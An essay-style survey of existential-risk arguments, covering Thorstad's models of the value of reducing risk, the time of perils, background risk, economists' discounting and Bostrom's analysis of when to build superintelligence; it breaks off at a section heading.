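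People often credit the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined it happening on many planets in *Pale Blue Dot*. A species discovers science and soon has the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations limit what they do with it and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The philosopher Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He agreed with Sagan that humanity's problem is more a lack of wisdom than an excess of technology.

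The most detailed criticism is Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, which discusses both writers. His model has a perilous period of some number of centuries, each with the same high risk, followed by a much lower risk for the rest of time. If the risk in the perilous period is 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two such centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. The later risk also has to be tiny. At 1% a century, the survivors would last 10,000 years on average, and at 0.01%, a million years. Thorstad mainly examines how much these conditions affect the value of reducing risk today.

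He also thinks the hypothesis conflicts with the usual reason for alarm. People who think the current risk is high generally do so because new technologies are so destructive, and future technologies will presumably be even more powerful. It would therefore be natural to expect the risk to rise, and anyone who expects it to fall has to explain what will reduce it.

Sagan and Ord's answer was wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals remain much as they are. Thorstad complains that neither writer explains why this should happen soon or how far it would lower the risk. He calculates that a government that rules a twentieth of the world's people, and cares only about them, already has a twentieth of the full reason to prevent extinction. Uniting the world would therefore multiply that reason by only twenty, far less than the hypothesis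 needs. But this seems to cover only half of what unity would do, which is to strengthen the motive for reducing the risk. Bostrom points out that a single world power would also eliminate wars and technology races, which are causes of the risk.

### What might bring the risk down

Better defences are a more concrete answer. The researcher Carl Shulman expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation lasts that long, and the EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists his reasons. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would protect people from any pathogen, whoever made it. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war would have the technology to survive the cold and darkness that followed. People could use local factories to rebuild an economy without long supply chains.

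Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, from 2020, gives a reason why societies might pay for all this. As people grow richer, a little more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they move workers and researchers into safety. In the model,

existential risk = δ × C^ε / H^β

where C is the output of ordinary goods, H is the output of safety, and δ, ε and β are constants. If both outputs grow tenfold, the risk changes by a factor of 10^(ε − β). With ε at 1 and β at 2, for example, it falls to a tenth of what it was. If ε is a little larger than β, safety has to grow faster than consumption, and Aschenbrenner proves that under a range of conditions a society that allocates its resources optimally will make it do so. The risk may go up for centuries before it falls towards zero.

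Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has several objections. In the model, consumption causes the danger, but the people most worried about extinction blame technology, which also makes safety work more productive. Adding workers can't always make the world safer either. Stopping a large asteroid would take new deflection technology, which Ord himself opposes developing because people could use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Finally, societies don't allocate their resources optimally. Each country would rather others paid to protect the world, and politicians facing an election have little reason to spend money on the distant future.

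The objection about optimal spending seems right, and governments' record on climate change supports it. The asteroid example is a weaker objection to Shulman's list, since an air filter seems hard to use as a weapon. Some defences are much less dangerous than others, and countries can buy many of the safer ones for their own benefit. But a filter does nothing against a hostile AI, so defences of this kind could remove only part of the danger.

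Settling other planets is the oldest proposal, and Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to do it. Thorstad agrees that it would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks combined at one in 10,000 over the next century, about 1/1,700 of his estimate of total existential risk. Most of the rest comes from AI and engineered pathogens, and Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would stop an AI able to take over the Earth. The distances between stars might protect people better, but humanity won't settle many star systems for millennia, which is too long because the perilous period has to be short.

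In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Rendall replies that settlements don't all need to survive. Some groups would leave the Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and might cut off all contact. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, can't travel by radio to a colony that refuses to listen. If even a minority of settlements survived, humanity could still have a long future.

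A reader objected that such an AI could send a probe, since a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and that a colony on a barren planet would be easier to destroy than the Earth. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits. Another reader pointed out that colonies might depend on equipment from the Earth for a long time. Settlement may well make the very long run safer, but on these timescales it seems more likely to come after the time of perils than to end it.

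### AI as the protector

The remaining proposal is that AI itself will end the danger. Bostrom argues that a well-built superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks, make fewer mistakes with dangerous technologies than people do, and, if it had no rivals, end wars and arms races. Shulman adds that aligned AI, which shares people's goals, could block misaligned AI and enforce treaties for billions of years. This is the only proposal that deals directly with the largest risk on Ord's list. It also makes the time of perils and the step risk almost the same question, since the safe period would begin when humanity completed the transition to aligned AI.

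Thorstad set this argument aside in a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, saying it raised too many questions for the space he had. He had called the hypothesis "probably false" in a 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, but *High risk, low reward* says that the arguments he considered are inconclusive.

*The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025) argues for still starting from a very low probability. The strong form of the hypothesis combines four claims: that the risk is 10–20% this century, that it will drop within a few centuries, that it will drop by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and that it will then stay low, without exception, for a million years or more. There are countless other stories about the distant future, and most must be very improbable because they can't all be true. The article argues that anyone who gives this one a probability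 of 1% should justify that figure. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom it criticizes, replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that his 1% was an illustration.

Thorstad is right that picking a number does not meet the burden. But his four claims are not independent. If the drop, its size and its permanence each had a 10% chance and were unrelated, the chance of all three would be one in 1,000. A single powerful protector would bring about all three at once, so their joint probability could be close to the probability of such a protector. That probability depends on whether people can build one and whether it would last.

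The protector would have to last, because one lapse in a million years might be enough for catastrophe. A system able to prevent every dangerous project on Earth for that long could equally keep a tyranny in power. Bostrom notes that better surveillance might help suppress terrorists but might also allow permanently stable totalitarian regimes, which would themselves be an existential catastrophe. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay raises the related difficulty that the argument now depends on the dangerous technology being able, in good hands, to reduce every other risk to zero.

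Even so, it's hard to rule this out. Rendall suggests a 5–10% chance that something, whether AI, settlement or an unforeseen development, will secure humanity's long-term survival. Asked why he chose 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, he said it was a subjective judgement. Even the lower figure would mean that doom isn't certain. Ord's one-in-six estimate covers only the years to 2100, so a risk of 20% a century for ever after that wouldn't lower it.

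## Whether lowering risk now is worthwhile if risk returns later

Suppose the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century forever. If a government gets people safely through this century, they face the same risk in the next, and the average wait for extinction is only five centuries. Thorstad has calculated the value of lowering the risk under such conditions, and his argument is the strongest successor to the argument from eventual doom. He concludes that if the risk is as high as many people who work on existential risk believe, lowering it is worth far less than they think.

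In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad challenges the "astronomical value thesis", the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. Its defenders usually argue that the future could contain so many lives that even a tiny chance of saving it outweighs almost anything one could do for people today. Thorstad accepts their ethics for the sake of argument and disputes only their calculations. He adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, counts people in the far future as much as people alive today, and ranks policies by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

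### The Simple Model

He starts from a model of Ord's with three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk, r. And every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. A century counts only if humanity reaches the end of it, so:

value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

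At a risk of 20% a century, the whole human future is worth 4v, the value of four centuries like the present one. At 0.1% a century, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later centuries. If f is one half, for example, the risk falls from 20% to 10%. The policy raises humanity's chance of getting through the century by f × r. If humanity does get through, it has had this century, worth v, and still has a future worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, so:

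value of the policy = fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more danger, but the future being protected is also shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. For the same reason, the imaginary Virginia law that halved a 1% yearly risk for ten years gained about five years, or about half a year for each year of halved risk. It would have gained the same if the yearly risk had been 0.1%.

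So a policy limited to this century can't be worth more than v, even if it removes the risk. Thorstad gives the example of an action that lowers this century's risk by one trillionth. If the future held 10^16 lives for certain, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving it would be worth 10,000 of them. In the Simple Model, the action is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, which for 8 billion people is less than one year of one person's life. Lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

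But v is still very large by any ordinary standard. Cutting this century's risk by a hundredth would be worth a year of life for everyone on Earth. So the fatalist can't use Thorstad's result to show that near-term policy makes no difference, even though extinction is certain in this model.

### Changing the assumptions

Halving a risk of 20% might be much harder than halving one of 2%, so it may be fairer to compare equal percentage-point reductions. If f stands for an absolute reduction, with 0.01 meaning one percentage point, the value is fv/r. Taking one point off a risk of 20% is then worth 0.05v, and taking one point off 2% is worth 0.5v, so on this measure, pessimism lowers the value of acting. The right measure depends on what a given effort can achieve, which nobody knows well. A large risk may include some dangers that are easy to remove, which would strengthen the pessimist's case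 for acting.

The future may also become more valuable as it goes on, because later centuries contain more people or better lives. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. If it grows with the square of the time, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². Thorstad also considers growth with the cube of the time, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in every direction. A 10% cut in this century's risk then has these values:

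| Value of later centuries | Risk 20% a century | Risk 2% a century | Risk 0.2% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Grows with the cube of time | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth raises every figure, but much more for optimists about risk than for pessimists, because few people live to see the richest centuries if the risk is 20%. Thorstad doubts that cubic growth could continue indefinitely, partly because demographers expect the population to shrink.

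A policy might instead lower the risk in every century, for example by founding an institution that lasts. Such a policy is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. If the risk is 20% a century, a permanent 10% cut would be worth five-ninths of v, and a permanent 90% cut would be worth 45v. The value grows without limit as f approaches 100%, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that would eliminate existential risk for all time.

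*Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (Vanderbilt University, 2023) summarizes the philosopher's paper in its headline, though the paper's result concerns how much reducing the risk is worth, not how to reduce it. Ord had made a similar point in *The Precipice*, observing that people who think the risk is low usually treat this as a reason to give it less priority.

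There is a limit to this result that is easy to miss. In the Simple Model, r stands for both the danger in this century and the danger in every later one. If the risk is r₁ in this century and r₂ in each later one, the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is

f × r₁ × v/r₂

Doubling r₁ doubles the value of the policy, and doubling r₂ halves it. So a greater danger in this century does deserve a greater effort, as people ordinarily assume. Pessimism weakens the case for acting only when it extends to centuries that the action can't affect. Thorstad's argument doesn't weaken that case for someone who thinks AI is very dangerous now and has no particular view about the year 2500.

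The formula also shows why the time of perils matters so much to Thorstad's opponents. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century after that. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 160v, compared with 0.1v if the risk stayed at 20%. If the later risk is 0.1%, the cut is worth 16v, and if it is 1%, only 1.6v. (Thorstad's text gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula both give 16v.) A longer period of danger also lowers the value. With a later risk of 0.01%, ten perilous centuries reduce it to 27v, and fifty reduce it to 0.1v, about the same as if the risk never fell.

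Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and will probably have a long and happy life if he survives. He should go to great lengths to survive the weekend. But if the same daily risk lasts for a year, he will almost certainly die whatever he does, and he might do better to enjoy the days he has. Similarly, if humanity's perilous period lasts N centuries and great safety follows, a given percentage cut in risk is worth most when the risk is about 1/N per century. Above that level, greater pessimism about risk weakens the case for acting. The threshold is about 50% per century if the period lasts two centuries, and about 10% if it lasts ten.

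Modelling risk by the century suits AI policy poorly, since a law may last only a few years. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán therefore rebuilt the model in yearly steps and let a policy's effects last for any length of time. One of his examples is a bill restricting the computing power available for AI, which a new government is likely to repeal after five years. In a worked case, he sets the risk at 0.2229% a year for a century (about 20% in total) and at 0.01% a year from then until the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is then worth about 29 years of human life at its present value, compared with about two and a half years if the risk stayed at 0.2229% forever. Even a short-lived law can have a large long-run value if people later find a way to make the world safe, because it raises the chance that they survive long enough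 to do so.

### Period risk and background risk

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied this reasoning to other people's published estimates, including one from Bostrom (2013). (*Ethics* published the article in 2024 as *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*.) Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

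The multiplication is correct, since 10^16 × 10^−8 is 10^8, but Thorstad considers it misleading because the reduction has to be in the cumulative risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in every century, it must be no more than about 1.8 in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long. (The working paper gives 1.6 in a million, but solving (1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8 gives about 1.84. The error doesn't affect the argument.) This limit is roughly 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20% a century. The seemingly tiny reduction therefore requires an enormous fall in risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive today can control.

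Ord replied in comments on the EA Forum page for *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He agreed about how low the risk must be for humanity to last a billion years, but pointed out that the policy Bostrom was valuing doesn't have to lower it that far. Later generations might do that, and today's policy would contribute to the benefit by keeping humanity alive until then. He also thought such low risks were possible, since the nautilus has lasted some 500 million years. He wrote that Bostrom's argument needs only a small chance of such a fall in risk, perhaps one in a million.

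Ord is right that a policy can be valuable because of what other people do later. But if the chance of a safe future were one in a million, Bostrom's estimate of 100 million lives would fall to 100. Ord's best guess of that chance is much higher, and the size of the estimate depends almost entirely on this guess.

Thorstad and Ord agree that keeping the risk low would be hard. Thorstad calculates that if this generation runs a 10% risk and humanity wants an average of one in a million, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. No generation can punish a later one for being careless. Ord has proposed a constitution for humanity, under which each generation would have a diminishing share of a finite "existential risk budget". Mathematically, the budget must be finite for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely.

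Thorstad's other main complaint is that such estimates ignore background risk, the existential risk from every source that a policy does not address. Preventing a pandemic is worth less if a war or a hostile AI would soon have killed everyone anyway. His example is a widely cited 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion on defences against biological catastrophe. They supposed that this would lower the risk of human extinction from biological causes by 1% of its value, and that extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 years of life, because Earth would otherwise have a population of 10 billion for the next million years.

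The highest of their three estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.5% to 2% a century. Thorstad keeps these numbers but assumes a total existential risk of 20% a century, nearly all of it from other sources. He then supposes the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, which is more realistic than a permanent reduction.

| Assumption | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
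| Humanity otherwise survives for a million years | $0.125 to $5 |
| Total risk of 20% a century, biological risk cut in every century | $50 to $200 |
| Total risk of 20% a century, biological risk cut in this century only | $250 to $1,000 |

The printed figure is $5, but the inputs give $0.50, so background risk raises the cost about 400 times at both ends of the range. The cost rises because background risk shortens the expected future of a population of 10 billion from a million years to a few centuries. If total risk is 1% a century instead of 20%, and is cut in every century, the cost is only $0.25 to $0.50.

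At $250 to $1,000 per year of life, the programme costs more than the benchmark of about $100 that Thorstad uses for the best global health charities, so a donor who wanted to do the most good would choose the charities. Governments, however, commonly value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, and by that standard the programme is very good value even though the calculation leaves out most of the future. The lower estimates of biological danger raise the cost, in one case from $18–$50 to $35,000–$100,000, which many governments would refuse to pay. A legislature's decision can therefore depend more on the size of the present danger than on the length of the future.

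Thorstad's third correction concerns population. Estimates like Bostrom's usually assume that humanity will fill the space available to it, but birth rates are falling almost everywhere. He reports a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if women have an average of 1.66 children each, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if humanity never suffers a catastrophe. That is two or three times the number of people who might live in a single century at a population of 10 billion. The projection would make the long-run stakes modest whatever the level of risk. However, it extends one trend over many centuries, and Thorstad advises readers to be uncertain about it.

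### When nobody knows the later risk

All these calculations use a single value for the later risk, but nobody knows the true value. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01% a century, and stays at that level for ever. The future is worth 4v in the first case and 9,999v in the second, so on average it is worth about 5,000v. Almost all of that value comes from the low-risk case, because humanity can expect to survive far longer in it. Averaging the two risks first would instead give a risk of about 10% a century and a future worth only 9v.

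Uncertainty about the level of risk doesn't by itself rescue the astronomical value thesis. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv whether the risk is 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century, so it is still worth fv when people are unsure which is true. The uncertainty helps the thesis only if this century could be dangerous and later ones safe. Suppose this century's risk is certainly 20%, and the risk in each later century is either 20% or 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%, is worth 0.1v if the safer future has no chance. It is worth about 2v if that chance is 1%, about 10v if it is 5%, and about 100v if it is 50%.

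The 5% is Rendall's lower estimate of the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. If that estimate is right, Thorstad's pessimistic figure is too low by a factor of about 100. That factor is based on humanity becoming safe at the end of this century, and it would be smaller if safety came later.

Ord uses this reasoning to defend the biosecurity study. If humanity had even a one-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus, that would add 1.25 million years to its expected future, more than the million years the study assumed. He accepts that if risk were certain to stay high, the benefit would fall from "overwhelming" to "large", but he thinks this assumption is more contentious than the study's. A commenter asked him why, and called this point the heart of the disagreement.

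Bentham's Bulldog takes an estimate that the future could contain 10^52 happy people and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right, which still leaves 10^48 people in expectation. Dividing the value of reducing risk by 100 hardly matters when the expected population is that large. He argues that to avoid this conclusion, Thorstad would have to believe that the probability of a future falls in proportion to its size, and that any doubt about this belief makes the expected population enormous again. He adds that even a short future could be valuable, since an advanced civilisation might create vast numbers of happy digital minds. If every century after this one were worth a million times as much as the present one, halving this century's risk would be worth about 400,000v even at a constant risk of 20%.

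These calculations are valid, but their answer depends on the most extreme futures anyone can imagine. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, used models to compare efforts to improve the far future with efforts to help people soon. He found that the case for the far future looks robust if one simply maximises expected value and is willing to rely on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. But on some plausible views of the facts, that case depends heavily on those probabilities.

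Thorstad's summary of one of these models shows how sensitive its result is to the assumed pace of space settlement. A donor with a million dollars can either buy 10,000 years of healthy life through global health work or raise humanity's chance of surviving the next millennium, after which humanity will spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Raising the chance of survival has the higher expected value if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. When Thorstad supposes that settlers take a thousand years to develop each new system before moving on, the later risk has to be below about 0.15% a century.

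People can refuse to let a one-in-a-trillion chance govern every decision and still take a 1% or 5% chance seriously, as they do when they buy insurance. Moderate chances of a fairly safe future are enough to make reducing risk now worth several centuries of human life. Giving it astronomical value requires either a good chance of extreme safety or a willingness to act on very small chances. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay argued that additional assumptions make the case less attractive to many people, including those who would have to pay for the risk reduction.

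### Extinction in economists' sums

Economists have long included extinction in their calculations, though it usually plays a small part. They commonly judge a policy by adding up the wellbeing it produces in every future year. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, set out the calculation in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). It multiplies each year's wellbeing by a discount factor, which shrinks as the year gets further away, and by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Wellbeing falls in a recession or a war and later recovers, but after an extinction the survival term stays at zero.

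If the yearly risk of extinction is constant, the expected value of the survival term shrinks by the same percentage every year, exactly as a discount factor does. This is how an allowance for extinction can serve as a discount rate. With the 0.1% a year that Rendall attributes to the Stern Review, a benefit a century from now counts for about 90% of its full value, and one a thousand years from now for about 37%. The whole future is then worth about 1,000 years at the present level. (This is 0.1% a year, or 9.5% a century, and so much gloomier than the 0.1% a century that gave a future of 999v.)

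Many philosophers think it wrong to count people for less merely because they live later. Thorstad points out that these philosophers can still discount the far future heavily, because future people may never exist. Discounting only for that possibility avoids some strange results of the higher rates that economists often use, which Leigh puts at 3% to 5% a year. At 5%, he notes, the life of Christopher Columbus would count for more than those of all 8 billion people alive today. At such rates, the background risk of extinction hardly changes the value of the future. With a discount rate of 3% before any allowance for extinction, the future is worth about 33 years with almost no risk and about 31 years with a risk of 0.2% a year.

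A fixed allowance for extinction risk works well enough for assessing a dam or a carbon tax that has little effect on humanity's survival. It is misleading for a policy intended to make extinction less likely, because the policy changes the risk that the allowance treats as fixed. An analyst who assessed an AI law using the Stern Review's rate, without lowering it for the years in which the law reduced the risk, would count the law's costs but miss its main benefit.

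### Counting only people now alive

The dispute about later risk matters much less if one counts only people who are already alive. Lowering this year's risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves about 800,000 lives in expectation (0.0001 × 8 billion), however long humanity lasts. Background risk only slightly reduces the number of years those people can expect to gain. Someone with 40 years left to live can expect about 38 if humanity also faces a 20% risk of extinction per century. The same risk reduces the expected length of humanity's future from thousands of centuries to four.

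Reducing risk by 0.01 percentage points is not trivial. If Ord's 10% risk from AI over a century were spread evenly, it would be about 0.1% a year, so a policy would have to remove a tenth of a year's risk, and nobody could directly measure whether it had done so. But people would plausibly pay a lot for it. Economists infer the value of a statistical life from what people will pay for small reductions in their own chance of dying. If the average person would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death this year, a policy that did this for all 8 billion people would be worth $800 billion.

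Leigh reports a more careful calculation by the economist Charles Jones, who asked how much it would be worth spending to reduce existential risk from AI. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1% of national income every year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. In his baseline version for purely selfish people, the figure is above 8%. Jones compares this with the roughly 4% of income that he estimates was worth giving up to limit deaths from COVID-19.

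Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that governments should rely on this kind of reasoning. They consider disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, whether or not anyone survives. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, with his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. This gives about 17% for the century and, if the risk is the same in every decade, 1.85% for the next ten years. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within the decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They acknowledge that assuming equal risk in every decade is questionable, because the worst danger from AI may be more than ten years away. Even so, they conclude from standard cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on prevention.

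They also think the appeal to future generations would justify policies too extreme for a democracy. If the loss of those generations outweighs everything else, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for a minuscule reduction in risk, which most voters would never accept. Thorstad's criticism doesn't affect the narrower argument. He writes in *High risk, low reward* that some efforts may be cost-effective enough to be justified by their benefits to people alive today, and that his models do little to challenge the case for these efforts.

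The narrower argument leaves out humanity's long-term future. If only living people count, a disaster that kills all 8 billion is 60% worse than one that kills 5 billion, even though humanity could recover from the second and not from the first. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges designed to help civilisation recover after a catastrophe. These would do little for most people alive today, so cost-benefit analysis gives a government little reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a government should build them only to the extent that its citizens care about humanity's future and are willing to pay.

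## The argument that everyone alive will die anyway, and when to build advanced AI

The Virginia legislator who says that everyone in the chamber will be dead within a century means that audits hardly matter. The same fact can also be used to argue for building advanced AI soon. Nobody can yet prevent deaths from old age and disease, but a sufficiently advanced AI might work out how. If so, people alive today have something to gain from building it, even if it might kill them. This argument treats the date of people's deaths as worth changing, so it isn't fatalistic.

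Bostrom (2026) develops this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within a few decades.

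### A patient deciding on surgery

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as Hellman did with nuclear deterrence. A roulette player can put the gun down and be safe, but Bostrom thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a slowly rising chance of a fatal attack each day. The operation might kill him at once or give him many healthy years. Whether and when he should have it depends on things like his tolerance for risk and whether a better surgeon may become available.

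Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which judges an act only by how it affects people who exist or will exist regardless of that act. In practice he counts the people alive now. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, and says that finding the best date to build advanced AI, all things considered, would require including them.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

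(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The 97% threshold depends mostly on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. The formula also treats a life 35 times as long as 35 times as good. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he also tries versions in which later years count for less. If people discount the future at 3% a year and face a constant chance of dying, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, the 40 years are worth about 18, and the threshold falls to about 44%.

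That is still a very high risk to accept. But the calculation assumes that the alternative is never building superintelligence, which hardly anyone wants. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, so it is more useful to ask how long to wait.

### The break-even rule for delay

In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk of a launch by a fixed percentage of its value each year, while people keep dying of other causes. Without discounting, these are some of the waits that maximise life expectancy:

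| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits are justified when research progresses at a moderate pace. If it makes almost no progress, waiting gains little, and if it progresses very fast, a short wait is enough.

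A general rule explains these figures. Let m be a person's chance of dying of ordinary causes in the coming year, x the risk of a launch now, and d the number of percentage points by which a year of safety research would lower that risk. Waiting a year costs m × (1 − x) × 1,400 years of expected life, because the person might die before a launch that would have succeeded. It gains about d × 1,400 years from the safer launch, plus one ordinary year in the meantime, which is small enough to ignore. So waiting pays when, roughly,

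d > m × (1 − x)

Delaying the transition to advanced AI by a year is worthwhile if the resulting reduction in transition risk outweighs the harm of waiting. The transition is a step risk, while the harm of waiting accumulates over time, like a state risk.

Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. If the launch risk is 20%, a year's delay must lower it by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. Research that cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year achieves almost exactly that in the first year and less afterwards, so the best wait is only eight months.

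This death rate is much too high for the next few years. It implies 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, whereas 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or about 0.8%. Many people alive today are young, and most of their risk of dying comes decades later. Using 0.8% in the same example lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less allowing for today's population aging. When the risk halves every year, the change is smaller, from 2.6 years to about 4.3. Bostrom's finding that the best delays are usually short therefore depends partly on a simplification that exaggerates the harm of waiting.

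### Humanity's survival and individual deaths

The rule's answer depends on what one counts as harm. If the only concern is humanity's survival, the harm of waiting a year is the background risk that a well-built superintelligence would have removed. McAleese (2022) applied the rule this way in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. On these guesses, delay reduces total risk unless the other dangers add more than about 1% a year.

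Natural dangers fall far short of that. Ord's estimate for them, one in 10,000 a century, adds only 0.0001 of a percentage point a year. Human-made dangers other than AI add much more. Subtracting Ord's 10% for AI from his total of one in six leaves almost 7% a century, or about 0.07% a year. A year of research would still lower the risk by about 15 times as much as waiting that year would raise it. McAleese calls his guesses very uncertain, but his guess about research could be ten times too high without changing the conclusion.

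Another way to judge delay is by how many people now alive die. A day's delay leads to up to 170,000 deaths, or 0.002% of the world's population, so it must lower the risk of extinction by about 0.002 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes. A year's delay must lower the risk by about 0.8 points, more than ten times the reduction needed if only humanity's survival mattered. McAleese's guess of a one-point reduction per year would narrowly pass this test too.

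The figure of 0.002 assumes that AI would have prevented all of those deaths. If it could prevent only a third of them, the required fall would also be a third as large. Slow distribution of new treatments wouldn't lower the figure in the same way, because a delay at the start pushes every later stage back by the same amount. The calculation also assumes that the launch would succeed. If an immediate launch had a 20% chance of killing everyone, it would save only 80% of the 170,000 in expectation, and the break-even figure would be 0.0017.

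Counting every death equally makes a larger difference. Most people who die on a given day are old, while extinction would also kill every child. If AI could cure diseases but not reverse ageing, the people it saved might gain ten years each, compared with the 40 years the average person would lose in an extinction. A day's delay would then need to lower the risk by only about 0.0005 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AI could make everyone young again, as Bostrom supposes, an 85-year-old would have as much to lose as a child, and it would be right to count their deaths equally.

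### Growth as the reward

People also want AI because it could make them richer. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when economic growth would justify a risk of extinction. In one of his models, a planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction in each year of use. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

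Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people at first value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI makes every later year 10% richer but puts all of those years at a 1% risk. At first, the expected loss for each later year is 6% of a year's consumption, so the 10% gain is worth the risk. As in Aschenbrenner's model, people value life more highly relative to consumption as they get richer. Once they value a year of life at more than ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss exceeds the gain and they should stop.

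If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of just over 4%. Economists commonly make both assumptions, but the acceptable risk is more than seven times as high under the first.

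In Jones's model, reductions in mortality can make much greater risks acceptable, presumably because the planner then weighs lives against other lives rather than against income. The argument for accepting a high risk therefore depends more on medicine than on wealth. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, added to the model the possibility that a pause would make AI safer. A correction in August 2025 reported an error in the code behind the table of optimal pauses. With the new code, pausing was best in some of the cases.

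### People who don't exist yet, and people who haven't agreed

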